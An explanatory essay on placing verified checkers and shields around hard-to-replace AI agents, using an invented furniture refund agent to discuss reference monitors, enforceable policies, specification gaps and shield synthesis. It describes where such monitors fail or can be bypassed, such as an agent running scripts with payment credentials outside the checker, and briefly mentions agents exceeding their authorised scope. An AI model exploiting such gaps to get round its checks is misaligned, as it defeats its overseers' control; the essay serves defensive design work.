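# Verified Checkers Around AI Models That Are Hard to Replace

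## What it means to put a checker around a model that is hard to replace

A checker is a component that sits between an AI model and whatever the model can affect. The model proposes an action, such as a payment or a change to a database, and the checker allows, blocks or changes it before it takes effect. Control engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. Researchers in reinforcement learning (the training of software by reward) build checkers called shields, which a computer derives from a safety rule and a model of the environment. *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits, based on proofs about a scientific model of the world.

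Some checkers are formally verified, which means their builders have a machine-checked mathematical proof that the checker meets its specification, the formal statement of what a system must or must not do. Nobody can yet prove this for the general behaviour of a large language model. Wrapping means leaving the model in place and adding a checker around it. Builders then have to verify the checker, a much smaller program, instead of the model.

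Putting a checker around a model is most attractive to an organisation whose model is entrenched, meaning that it tends to stay because replacing it would cost so much. In 2026, AI developers reported that agents had exceeded their authorised scope, which made checks outside the model more urgent. It is less clear whether a checker reduces an organisation's dependence on its model, or makes that dependence easier to tolerate and adds a second component that is hard to remove.

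### A refund agent that its owner cannot easily replace

Larkfield, an invented company, sells furniture online. Its customer-service agent runs on a language model that an outside vendor hosts. The model reads a customer's message, looks up the order and decides whether to issue a refund. It issues refunds through tool calls, which are structured requests that other software carries out. Each refund request contains an order number, an amount and a destination. Larkfield has a two-year record of mostly sensible refunds, but no proof of anything about the model.

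Larkfield's order system, payment software and complaints log all expect the model's output in one exact format, and this requirement can disqualify a replacement. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes moving a question-answering product at the software company Verint to a new model. Two candidates were ruled out early because they could not reliably produce the XML the product needed. Larkfield's staff have also spent months tuning the prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each customer message. How much of this work carries over to a new model varies. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that adapting prompts took significant effort even with a purpose-built set of tests, whereas Casey and colleagues found their old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new models.

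Replacing a model can take less time than changing users' habits and getting its successor approved. In 2026 the US Department of Defense ordered Anthropic's Claude off its networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to the contractor Palantir who called the swap itself simple. The rest was slower, partly because users had learned which of Claude's outputs needed a second look and any successor had to pass security reviews. In a report carried by Air Force Times, the head of one government contractor put recertification at 12 to 18 months. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* includes the department's confirmation that it had stopped using Claude, eight months after it designated the company a supply-chain risk. So "entrenched" means only that a model takes a lot of time and work to remove.

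### Replace, retrain or wrap

Larkfield worries that its agent will one day issue a refund it shouldn't. If it replaced the model, it would bear all the costs above and still have an unverified model. The new model may well be better on average, but that is weak evidence about rare events like a bad refund.

Larkfield could retrain the model on examples of good and bad refunds, if the vendor allows it. Retraining shifts the model's tendencies without limiting what it can do. It can also change other behaviour unintentionally, so Larkfield would have to retest the agent, and its auditors might want to review it again.

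The organisation could instead wrap the model in a checker and keep the integrations, the prompt and what its staff have learned. The wrapped model makes the same proposals as before, so its mistakes remain too. A checker that can only allow or block will stop some bad proposals, but it can't supply good ones that the model fails to make. If the agent wrongly turns away a customer with a broken chair, there is no proposed refund for the checker to examine. Wrapping also doesn't oblige the vendor to keep the model running. Casey and colleagues report that hosts withdrew the models under their products roughly every 12 months. An organisation can wrap the model now and replace it later, and will probably have to do so if the model is hosted.

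### One refund, from proposal to payment

A customer writes that a chair from order 4417 arrived broken. The model reads the message, looks up the order and proposes a tool call to refund $430 for order 4417 to the card on file. The call is text in a fixed format. Larkfield's software sends it to the checker instead of the payment system, so no money has moved yet.

The checker first assembles the facts that its rules need. Larkfield permits a refund of at most $500, never above the price paid, only to the original payment method, and only once per order. The refund amount is in the call, but the checker has to get the price, the original payment method and the refund history from the order database, because a model that had misread the order would repeat its error in anything it reported about it. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a checker for language-model agents, explicitly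 distinguishes between record fields that software computes directly from the state of the system and fields that a language model fills in by reading text, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Fixed rules then turn the finished record into "allow" or "deny".

The rules can be short. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a checker for agents that uses Cedar, an open-source language for writing permissions. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides every rule that permits it. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses a refund tool as its example. The stated requirement is to allow refunds of $500 or less, but the rule permits only amounts under $500, so a refund of exactly $500 would be denied. This is a very small specification gap, a difference between what the specification forbids and what people wanted to prevent. Even a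 flawless checker would deny that refund, because it enforces the rule as written.

Suppose the $430 refund passes. In the checker from *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), an approved call uses up its allowance before the tool runs, so a failed attempt still counts. This is the cautious choice for refunds, because a payment request that times out may have gone through anyway, and a second try could pay the customer twice. The drawback is that a customer whose refund really did fail has to wait for a clerk.

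When the checker rejects an action, a fallback takes over, which can be a person, a procedure or a simpler controller. Larkfield's fallback is the clerk. The agent must also be told of the rejection. *Kairos* (2026), a design for monitoring agents from the host computer, requires this because an agent that is not told of a refusal may carry on as if its action had taken effect. In that case, Larkfield's agent would tell the customer that the money was on its way.

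### The reference monitor

The requirements for a component in this position are more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, was working on a problem of the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them would write their own programs, and any of those programs might be hostile. Operating systems of the day ran to more than 100,000 instructions, and Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate one. The alternative was to place a single mechanism, the reference monitor, in the path of every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs. Anderson set three conditions for it:

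- Every access goes through it, including those of the operating system itself.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test, which Anderson equated with being "capable of being proved to be correct".

All three conditions apply to Larkfield, and the condition on access is the hardest to maintain. A checker on the refund tool checks only the refunds made through that tool. If the agent can also run scripts on a machine that holds the payment password, it can move money without going through the checker. *Kairos* raises this objection to checkers at the level of tool calls, which cover only the actions an agent declares, and places its monitor where data enters and leaves the host. *Tether* (2026) adds that existing monitors for agents assume structured calls with known effects. "Refund order 4417" fits that assumption, but a terminal command often does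 not.

To prevent tampering, Shivakumar and colleagues let the agent propose calls but not change the rules or issue approvals. They concede that their boundary inside a Python program does not isolate arbitrary Python code, so the protection may not cover an agent that can run such code.

The size condition rules out using a second language model to review the first one's commands, which many production systems do, according to *Tether*. Such a reviewer may catch many problems, and its owner can arrange for it to see every action, but like the first model, it is large and nobody can prove it correct.

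Anderson warned that attackers had repeatedly broken into systems whose security was "added on", mostly because those systems could not properly isolate a hostile user. A checker around an entrenched model is also added on, but it could avoid the same failure if the model is properly isolated. At Larkfield, this means that only the software behind the checker can use the payment credentials.

### What "verified" can refer to

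Vendors and researchers apply the word "verified" to at least three different things, and a buyer should ask which one is on offer.

"Verified" may refer to the checker's code. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language in which a machine can check proofs. They proved, among other things, that a forbidding rule always wins and that any request no rule permits is denied. But customers run a separate program written in Rust, which has about 15,700 lines, compared with roughly 1,700 in the Lean model. The team compares the two on millions of random inputs but has not proved them equal. Work on the proofs exposed 4 bugs, and testing exposed 21 more, many of them in parts that the proofs never covered, such as the parser. Shivakumar and colleagues instead run the compiled Lean code itself. Their trusted base, everything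 that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, still includes the Lean compiler and the Python code that translates rules and passes calls along.

"Verified" may refer to the rules. Zhang and colleagues use Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, to look for any record that their rules would handle in a way that breaks a stated safety property. For Larkfield, the property might be that no refund above $500 goes through without a clerk's approval. If Z3 finds such a record, the rules need fixing. If it shows that none exists, the rules satisfy the property for every record that the format can express. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a related commercial service that uses automated reasoning to flag rules that are too loose, too strict or impossible to satisfy. These checks don't test whether a record is true. If the language model in *ActGov*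 misidentifies where an argument came from, sound rules will be applied correctly to a false record, and the decision may be wrong for the actual situation.

Most people hope "verified" means that the agent, checker, tools and surroundings together never produce the bad outcome. Proving this requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the environment can respond to actions. For Larkfield, it would have to cover payments that time out, databases that lag and customers who ask twice. Shivakumar and colleagues analyse entire sequences of calls in this way, within set bounds, and they state that their conclusions assume the modelled tool results and reviewer decisions include every case that matters.

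### The guarantee is conditional

A verified checker can guarantee at most that a harm cannot occur if every action passes the checker, the specification captures that harm, and the world model covers reality.

Let W be the set of courses of events that the world model allows when every action passes the checker, and let F be the set that the specification forbids. The proof shows that W and F have no member in common. Now let R be the set of courses of events that can really happen, and H the set of harmful ones. If every real action passes the checker and the world model allows for everything that can really happen, R lies inside W. If the specification forbids every harmful course of events, H lies inside F. When all these conditions hold, R and H have no member in common, so no harmful course of events can really happen.

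The proof establishes only the middle step. The other two premises, that R lies inside W and that H lies inside F, are claims about Larkfield's business that no theorem prover can settle. Larkfield might forget that its agent can also issue store credit, which the refund rules do not mention. Two requests for the same order might also arrive in the same second, so that neither check finds an earlier refund on file. Shivakumar and colleagues exclude this case from their formal results by assuming one call at a time. If a premise is false, harm may not follow, but the proof no longer rules it out. If Larkfield gives each of the three premises a 2 per cent chance of being false, the argument can only bound the chance of harm at 6 per cent, even if the code is perfect.

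The model does not appear in this argument. W contains whatever the model might propose, sensible or not, so this kind of guarantee could in principle still hold after the model is replaced. This is the best reason to think that wrapping might weaken lock-in. It applies only if the checker does not itself rely on a model for its facts, and *ActGov* relies on one for some of them.

The argument also doesn't show that any customer gets a refund, since a checker that refused every call would satisfy it. Real checkers can come to refuse too much, because they often have to judge where data came from and what the user intended. *Kairos* points out that a monitor limited to yes or no must then err towards blocking legitimate work or towards letting attacks through. Shivakumar and colleagues therefore run two searches over their rules, one for forbidden sequences of calls and one for sequences that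 finish the job.

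## Choosing rules that can be enforced and writing them formally

Someone has to choose the rules that Larkfield's checker will enforce, and some requirements are beyond any checker, however carefully people write them. A checker that can only allow or block actions can enforce "No refund exceeds the order value" but not "Every customer with a broken chair gets a refund." Computer scientists worked out much of the boundary between enforceable and unenforceable rules around 2000, with security software in mind, and it applies to AI agents with a few changes.

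### Safety and liveness

A safety property is a requirement that some bad thing never happens. Any violation can be detected from a finite history, because the bad thing has happened by some step and no later step can undo the violation. If Larkfield pays out $600 on a $430 order, the log up to that payment is enough to prove the breach.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "every complaint eventually gets an answer". No finite history can violate it, because an unanswered complaint may still get an answer later.

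In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a system's steps and halt it when its next step would break the policy. He proved that three limits on these monitors together restrict them to enforcing safety properties. A monitor watches only one run of the system, so the policy must apply to each run separately. It can't see future steps, so it can't allow a bad stretch that later steps might make up for, since the system might stop before then. And it has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, so every forbidden run must have broken the policy by some definite step.

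In one of his examples, which is close to Larkfield's business, a monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver the service once a customer has paid, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing. Similarly, a checker can stop Larkfield's agent from closing a complaint without a decision, but it can't make the agent decide.

Larkfield might try to fix the rule about answers by adding a 14-day deadline. That would make it a safety property, because a violation can be detected on day 15. A checker still can't enforce it, because time passes even when the checker blocks the agent. Schneider makes this point about limits on how long a user may wait for a resource, saying that a monitor can enforce a limit counted in the system's own steps but not one counted in seconds. The practical solution is an alarm that sends the complaint to a clerk on day 12.

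Rules about secrets are hard to enforce for a different reason. Suppose the agent must not let customers find out that their account carries a fraud flag. Whether a reply reveals the flag depends partly on what the agent would have written to the same customer without it, and a monitor has access to only one of those two conversations. It can enforce a stricter rule instead. Schneider describes a monitor with two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", that forbids sending any message in the second state. Larkfield's version would restrict the agent to standard letters once it has looked at the flag. That prevents the leak, provided that the choice of letter doesn't depend on the flag, but it also blocks many harmless messages.

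### Holding actions back and adding new ones

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) analysed monitors that can halt a program, suppress an action while the program continues, or insert an action that the program never proposed. These monitors can enforce more than monitors that can only halt the program, including some properties that are not safety properties.

An edit automaton can enforce a rule such as "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation to the customer" by holding the refund back until the agent proposes the confirmation, then releasing both. If the agent never proposes the confirmation, the refund is never released, so the rule still holds.

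Most checkers for agents can't do this because they have to decide about each call when it arrives. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses almost the same rule to separate the two designs. Once such a checker allows a payment, nobody can reverse it, but if it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an agent that was about to confirm. Ray proves that such checkers can enforce only safety policies if they must never disturb a compliant agent. Letting them replace one action with another doesn't widen the class of policies they can enforce.

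Holding actions back has a drawback for a language-model agent, which usually waits for the result of one call before it makes the next. If the checker holds a refund until the confirmation is sent, and Larkfield's agent sends the confirmation only after it learns that the refund went through, neither will ever go out. Inserting the confirmation is easier, since ordinary software can fill in a standard letter. But to correctly insert a refund for the customer whose broken chair the agent ignored, the checker would have to judge the claim, which is the job Larkfield gave the model.

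### Reading a program before it runs

Agents increasingly propose programs as well as single calls. Larkfield's agent might write a script to process a backlog of refunds, and a checker could try to evaluate the script by analyzing its code.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that no method can confirm every safe program without also confirming some unsafe ones. For example, a script could search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and refund every customer if it finds one. The script is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem since the eighteenth century, is true. More generally, a program can begin with any computation and misbehave only if that computation ends, and no procedure can determine for every computation whether it will end. A checker that reads code can still confirm every violation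 eventually, by running the program until the violation occurs.

This only appears to contradict Schneider, for whom a monitor can enforce rules like "never do X". The difference is when the checker has to decide. A checker on the payment call doesn't need to determine in advance whether the script will ever request a bad refund, because it waits for the request and denies it.

If Larkfield has to judge scripts in advance anyway, it can accept only those of a simple, recognisable form. This excludes every unsafe script but also rejects some safe ones. In Pérez-Acle's experiments on small finite models, accepting only models with no forbidden operation anywhere admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe models with three states and 47.3 per cent of those with five. Hard cases are rare unless someone builds them on purpose. Among 2.2 million random programs, a test run of 128 steps caught all of those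 known to be unsafe. This result offers Larkfield little assurance if a customer can influence what the script contains.

### Harm done by words

Suppose the agent falsely tells a customer that damage during assembly isn't covered, and she gives up. She loses $430, but the agent never used the refund tool. It only sent a message, as it does thousands of times.

A rule against harmful advice doesn't specify a clear action to check. This message was harmful because it was false, she believed it, and she would otherwise have pressed her claim. She believed it and decided not to press her claim only after it was sent, and no log records either fact. Persuasion is even harder to check for, because every sentence in a persuasive message can be true.

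A checker that tries to judge the text itself offers a different guarantee. Ray contrasts a cap on total transfers, where software can compute the total from the data, with a ban on emailing personal information, where a fallible judge has to decide what counts as personal. With such a judge, the owner can only trade misses against false refusals. The information available about the proposed action limits how good that trade-off can be, and combining judges that use the same information cannot overcome the limit.

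Sometimes Larkfield can replace a rule about words with a rule about events. A checker can't enforce "never mislead a customer about her rights", but it can enforce "never close a damage complaint before the eligibility tool has run on it", which is a safety property. This rule catches the assembly case if the tool is right and its result reaches the customer, but it doesn't block a message that persuades her not to complain.

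In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which contains the proof, lists approval workflows and policy engines as guardrails. But the theorem is about prompts that a policy should block, and Larkfield's refund rule doesn't read prompts. It would reject a $10,000 refund because 10,000 is more than 430, whatever message led the agent to propose it. The result seems relevant to an action checker only where the checker takes its facts from a model's reading of text. The announcement also needs a qualification for filters, since a filter that blocked every prompt would be finite and robust.

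### Two refund rules in logic

Larkfield's first rule is that a refund may not exceed the order value. For a refund request r, let amount(r) be the sum requested, order(r) the order it names, and value(o) the price the customer paid for order o. The rule is:

execute(r) → amount(r) ≤ value(order(r))

The arrow means "only if". To apply the rule, the checker needs the request and one figure from the order database.

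The second rule limits the refunds that one customer can receive in a day. Let c be the customer, d the day, L the limit, and spent(c, d) the total that the checker has already approved for that customer on that day:

execute(r) → spent(c, d) + amount(r) ≤ L

Whenever the checker allows a refund, it adds amount(r) to spent(c, d).

To enforce this rule, the checker needs a memory of past actions. Suppose the limit is $600 and a customer requests a refund of $430. If she has had no refund today, the checker should allow it. If she had $300 back for a lamp this morning, the total would be $730 and the checker should deny it. The request is identical in both cases, so a checker that used only the request and the order value would give the same answer both times, and one of those answers would be wrong.

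Ray treats a rule of this kind, with a separate counter for each recipient and day, and notes that the day has to come from a trusted clock. If the agent supplied the date, it could start a fresh allowance at any time. Counters that only go up also keep the rules easy to analyse. If a policy has two counters that can also go down, and can test them without restriction, no algorithm can decide in every case even whether the policy is trivial. This is another reason for the cautious choice of Shivakumar and colleagues, whose checker counts a failed attempt against the allowance and so never has to subtract anything.

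The memory can be kept outside the checker. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), each check is a function of the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database, so past refunds count only if the database already contains them. If Larkfield's payment system posts refunds overnight, such a check would find a total of zero all day. The same design lets a call through when the check crashes, which avoids false refusals but means the rule is enforced only while the checking code works.

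### Four kinds of specification gap

Both rules are precise, and Larkfield could still lose money in ways that neither prevents.

A rule may be missing. The agent can also send replacement furniture, and no rule covers replacements, so a customer can get both her $430 back and a second chair. Schneider saw the same risk in his rule against sending messages after reading a file, which works only if its author has found every way to send a message, including obscure ones deep inside the system.

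A definition may be wrong. Suppose value(o) looks up the list price instead of the price paid. A customer who bought a $430 chair on sale for $300 could then get $430 back. The rule is the one Larkfield wanted, and a proof about it would easily succeed, but "value" is defined incorrectly.

The checker may lack access to a relevant fact. For example, a customer might request a refund after asking her bank to reverse the charge. Larkfield's order database doesn't include the bank's record, so the refund would pass every rule and she would receive the money twice.

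Finally, harm may build up over many permitted steps. People post online that Larkfield's agent refunds anyone who mentions a wobbly leg, and over one weekend 300 customers claim $480 each. Every refund is below the order value and the customer's daily limit, but together they cost Larkfield $144,000.

Larkfield can fix the missing rule and the wrong price in an afternoon, once somebody notices them. Catching the wobbly-leg claims requires another counter that covers all customers together, and a limit that will sometimes delay honest claims. Larkfield can't catch the bank dispute by rewording the rules, because it needs data from another company.

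### Turning a written policy into logic

Most organisations start with a policy document, which a person or a program has to translate into formulas. Suppose Larkfield's document contains this sentence: "Customers who report damage within 30 days receive a full refund of up to $500."

AWS sells a product, Automated Reasoning checks, that performs such translations. AWS says the software identifies the key concepts in the document, splits the text into units, translates each unit into logic, validates the translations and combines them into one model. The customer can then review and edit the rules and variables. According to *VERAFI* (2025), the product implements a published method in which a language model does the translating.

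Larkfield's sentence is hard to translate because it can be read in several ways. The 30 days might run from the order or from delivery. For a $700 sofa, "up to $500" might mean that the customer gets $500, or that the case falls outside the policy and goes to a clerk. *FOL-Proof* (2026) therefore treats a sentence as having a set of admissible readings. Its software certifies a translation that is logically equivalent to at least one reading the software has derived. The certificate rules out many mistakes, but it doesn't show that the translator picked the reading Larkfield meant.

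The order database also has no field for "damage". *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates requirements into a logic of events over time, found this kind of missing vocabulary to be the main limitation when formalising driving law. Larkfield could add a damage field, but if the language model fills it in from the customer's photograph, the checker depends on the model again.

Machine translation has an advantage in breadth. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes one language-model process that drafts rules in AWS's Cedar language and another that criticises them. On a set of medical tasks, the resulting rules covered substantially more of the written policy than the hand-coded rules of earlier work. People who code rules by hand tend to run out of time. But a rule can cover a sentence of the policy and still encode its meaning incorrectly.

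### What the accuracy figures measure

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", where the responses are text. AWS presents the product as a way to test a model's text against a policy and explain why a statement is right or wrong. For Larkfield, it might catch the false claim about damage during assembly, but it would not replace the checker on the refund tool.

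There seems to be no public account of how AWS measured the 99 per cent, including which policies it used, how many answers it tested, or who decided which answers were correct. "Up to" makes the figure a best case, and accuracy on correct responses doesn't necessarily show how many wrong ones get through. A later AWS post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, limits the claim to "unambiguous translations" from ordinary language into logic. That excludes cases like the $700 sofa, the ones Larkfield would most like help with. Until AWS publishes its method, a buyer should treat the figure as advertising and test the system on its own policy.

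Researchers have measured this kind of translation elsewhere, though mostly for their own systems. *Inverting the Shield* (2026) reports 92.06 per cent strict accuracy on rules taken from 16 policy sources, including OpenAI and Meta. Even if that figure is accurate, the translations would still need review. If a policy has 20 rules and errors occur independently, the chance that all 20 translations are right is about 19 per cent.

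There is also reason to doubt that result because the judge was a language model. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reports a rerun of another group's pipeline, in which one model translates a mathematical statement into formal language, a second translates it back, and a third compares the result with the original. The rerun reproduced the reported accuracy of 97 per cent, but when the researchers checked the translations by hand, 67 per cent were right. These were mathematical statements, so the size of the drop may not carry over to refund policies. It is still the most useful number here because people outside the original project did the checking.

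*NeuroSTAR* removed 48.43 per cent of the data in existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. Its system then scored 96.4 and 100 per cent on the two strictest sets that remained. Translation works impressively well on clear sentences, but nobody has removed the unclear ones from Larkfield's policy document.

### Better proofs move the trust to the specification

Proofs are getting easier to produce, partly because language models can now write many of them. In *interwhen* (2026), a model reads a policy, writes a specification, and then writes checking code and a Lean proof that the code is consistent with the specification. If the model wrongly reads "within 30 days" as 30 days from the order, the specification will contain that mistake, the code will implement it, and the proof will still be valid.

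Better proving cannot fix this, because the proof starts from the specification. As proving improves, code becomes less likely to break the rules, so a larger share of the remaining risk lies in the rules themselves. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". He argues that validating specifications is now the main bottleneck. Tests can show that code is wrong, but a specification can be checked only against what its user intended.

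A defender of verified checkers can reply that people find gaps all the time, since solvers produce counterexamples and experts audit the rules, and that each repair is permanent. There is much truth in this, and Lahiri supplies some of the evidence. He grades specifications on soundness, which means not rejecting correct behaviour, and completeness, which means rejecting incorrect behaviour. Software estimates completeness by taking examples with known right answers, altering the answers, and counting how many of the alterations the specification rejects. Larkfield could do this with refunds its clerks have already decided, by raising the amounts or swapping the payment cards and checking whether its rules reject the changes.

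The method has caught errors that experts missed. In one case, expert reviewers had rated as "strong" a machine-written specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, but it didn't require the result to include every shared element. A program that always returned an empty list would have passed. Reviewers tend to check that each line of a specification is true, as every line was here, and they overlooked the missing requirement.

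People do better when they judge concrete cases. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that generates several candidate programs from one request, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the idea would suit Larkfield. Its staff would struggle to audit a page of logic, but they could quickly say what should happen to the $700 sofa. AWS describes a similar approach, in which its refinement engine diagnoses failed tests and proposes changes to the logic, and a person has to approve each change.

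How much this helps Larkfield depends on the gap. Example cases will expose the wrong definition of "value" as soon as one of them involves a sale. A solver can find a weekend of permitted refunds that adds up to $144,000, but only after someone has stated a limit for the weekend. The missing rule on replacements is harder to find, because if the policy document doesn't mention replacements, every translation of it will probably omit them too, and a tool that looks for disagreements between translations will find none. The bank dispute can't turn up as a counterexample, because no variable in the formal model stands for it. Larkfield will discover it only by comparing its refunds with what the bank reports.

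So the reply holds for errors about things the specification already mentions, but it is much weaker for things nobody thought to include. Larkfield will learn about many of those from losses and near misses, and its repairs will tend to fit the model that caused the incidents. If the present agent is too generous about wobbly legs, Larkfield will end up with good rules about wobbly legs, but a replacement model may be too generous about something else.

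## Computing which actions are safe with a shield

Larkfield's checker needs only one request, one price and one running total to apply its two refund rules. Other actions break no rule when the agent takes them but can make a later breach unavoidable. Suppose the agent could promise a customer a refund of up to $430, with an inspector deciding the exact sum. The customer has already had $300 refunded today, and her daily limit is $600. The promise itself pays out no money, so the checker would allow it. If the inspector awards her the full $430 the same day, Larkfield has to break either its promise or its limit.

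To prevent this, the checker has to block the promise, which requires working out beforehand what each action could lead to. A computer can do this for every state in a model of the environment, and the result is called a shield.

### The first shields corrected hardware

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, addressed a problem much like that of an organisation with a model that is hard to replace. Chip designers buy components from other companies, often without the source code, and many designs are too complex to verify. Bloem and colleagues proposed attaching a small circuit that reads a component's inputs and outputs and corrects any output that would break a critical rule. Software computes the circuit from the rules alone.

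The paper's main example is a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may be complicated, with car sensors, pedestrian buttons and adjustments for the weather. The shield enforces only three rules: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and the green light never switches from one road to the other without both being red in between.

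A traffic light has to show something at every moment, so this shield has to replace an unsafe output immediately. It can't halt the system as Schneider's monitors do, or hold an output back as edit automata do. Bloem and colleagues added a rare fault to a controller that made it switch the green light directly from the farm road to the highway. The shield showed red to both roads for one step, then passed on the controller's outputs unchanged until the next fault.

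Bloem and colleagues also wanted the shield to interfere as little as possible. After a violation, it may differ from the component for at most k steps in a row. To do this, it must track every correct output that the component could have given instead of the faulty one. This tracking makes the computing time grow exponentially, in the worst case, with the number of states needed to express the rules. For an arbiter, a circuit that decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection, the computation took 0.1 seconds for the smallest sets of rules and 242 seconds for a set with 18 states. For three of the nine sets, it had not finished after an hour. Bloem and colleagues argue that critical rules are usually few and simple.

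The software doesn't use the component's internal workings, so the same shield works for any component with the same inputs and outputs. Bloem and colleagues present this as an advantage for certification, because the shield stays valid when the component's design changes.

### From a rule to a set of safe actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the method to agents that learn by trial and error. In one example, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank, trying to learn how to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

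The builder first writes the rules in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The rule for closing the valve is:

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

If the valve closes at one step, it must stay closed for the next two. Software turns the rules into an automaton, a set of states with transitions between them. The states record how long the valve has been open or closed, and breaking any rule leads to an error state.

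The builder also supplies an abstract model of the environment. In the tank example, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litres flow out. The model can leave out energy use, because no safety rule mentions it, and it needs no probabilities. But it has to allow for everything the real tank can do.

The software then combines the automaton and the model into a game. At each step, the environment picks an observation that the model permits, such as a new water level, and the system picks an action. The system loses if the game reaches the error state. The game for the tank has 602 states.

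To solve the game, the software first removes the error state. It then removes every state from which the environment can force the game into a removed state, and repeats this step until there are none left to remove. The remaining states are the winning region. In each of them, the shield allows the actions that keep the game in the winning region however the environment responds.

The tank's shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve has to stay open for three seconds and may let in 2 litres each second, so a tank at 94 litres could reach 100. When the level gets low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow can drain 3 litres. The software derived both limits from the rules and the model, and neither is written in the rules themselves.

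Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the real environment stays within the model, the rules always hold and the shield always leaves at least one action available. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, that action creates a risk that no later choice can remove. If a shield blocks too much, the builder should therefore look for the cause in the rules or the model.

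### A vehicle approaching a wall

A small example shows how states are removed. A vehicle is d metres from a wall and has speed v. At each step, it changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1, without going below zero, and then moves forward by the new speed. It crashes if d falls below zero. The environment has no moves in this example, so a state is lost only if every action leads to a crash or to a state that is already lost.

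Take the states with v = 4. Even if the vehicle brakes, it moves 3 metres in the next step, so the first pass removes the distances 0, 1 and 2. From 4 metres it would survive that step, but it would then be 1 metre from the wall at speed 3, and the next braking step would carry it 2 metres. The second pass therefore removes the distances 3 and 4, and the third removes 5. From 6 metres the vehicle can move 3, then 2, then 1, and stop exactly at the wall, so that state stays. In general, the vehicle can still stop if:

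d ≥ (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2

Suppose the vehicle is at d = 6 with v = 3. The shield looks at where each action leads:

| Action | New speed | New distance | Distance needed to stop | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2 | 4 | 1 | Allow |
| Hold speed | 3 | 3 | 3 | Allow |
| Accelerate | 4 | 2 | 6 | Block |

Accelerating leaves the vehicle 2 metres from the wall, so it doesn't crash in that step. A checker that tested only one step ahead would allow this, but the vehicle would then hit the wall in the next step whatever action it took.

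### A brake that acts one step late

Now suppose that every command takes effect one step late, and that the builder left this delay out of the model. At d = 6 and v = 3, the vehicle holds its speed, which the shield allows. It reaches d = 3 and v = 3, which the shield classifies as safe because 3 metres is exactly enough to stop. The shield now allows only braking, so the vehicle brakes, but because of the delay it travels one more step at speed 3 and reaches the wall. When the brake takes effect, the speed falls only to 2, and the vehicle crashes.

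The software solved the game correctly, and the vehicle took only actions the shield allowed. But the proof didn't apply to this vehicle, because it was for one whose brakes respond promptly, and this vehicle's brakes didn't.

A correct model would make the pending command part of the state. At speed 3, the delayed vehicle needs 3 metres to stop if the pending command is to brake, 6 if it is to hold speed, and 10 if it is to accelerate. With a hold pending at d = 6, a correct shield would allow only braking. A builder who isn't sure whether there is a delay can include both possibilities in the model. The vehicle then stays safe either way, but it will brake earlier than it needs to if there is no delay.

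If the environment does something that their model of it rules out, Alshiekh and colleagues count this as a win for the system, because the system only has to behave correctly in environments that fit the model. The game then enters a "paradise state" that the system can never lose from. A shield built exactly this way would therefore allow every action from then on, just when the builder has most reason to distrust the model.

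It seems much better to treat the mismatch as an alarm and hand control to a fallback. For the vehicle, the model predicts that braking at d = 3 and v = 3 leads to d = 1 and v = 2, but the sensors would report d = 0 and v = 3, and the alarm would come too late. If the vehicle had braked once on an open road, the same mismatch would have revealed the delay harmlessly.

### Before or after the agent chooses

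Alshiekh and colleagues describe two kinds of shield. A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses, giving it a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield acts after the agent chooses, checking the action and replacing it if it is unsafe. The agent can also submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

A preemptive shield needs an agent that reliably chooses from the list of permitted actions it is given. For an entrenched model, a post-posed shield is usually the realistic option, because it works with a finished agent, even one that has no information about the shield. Larkfield could put a list of permitted actions in its agent's prompt, but nothing would force the model to stay on the list, so Larkfield would still need to check each action the model chose.

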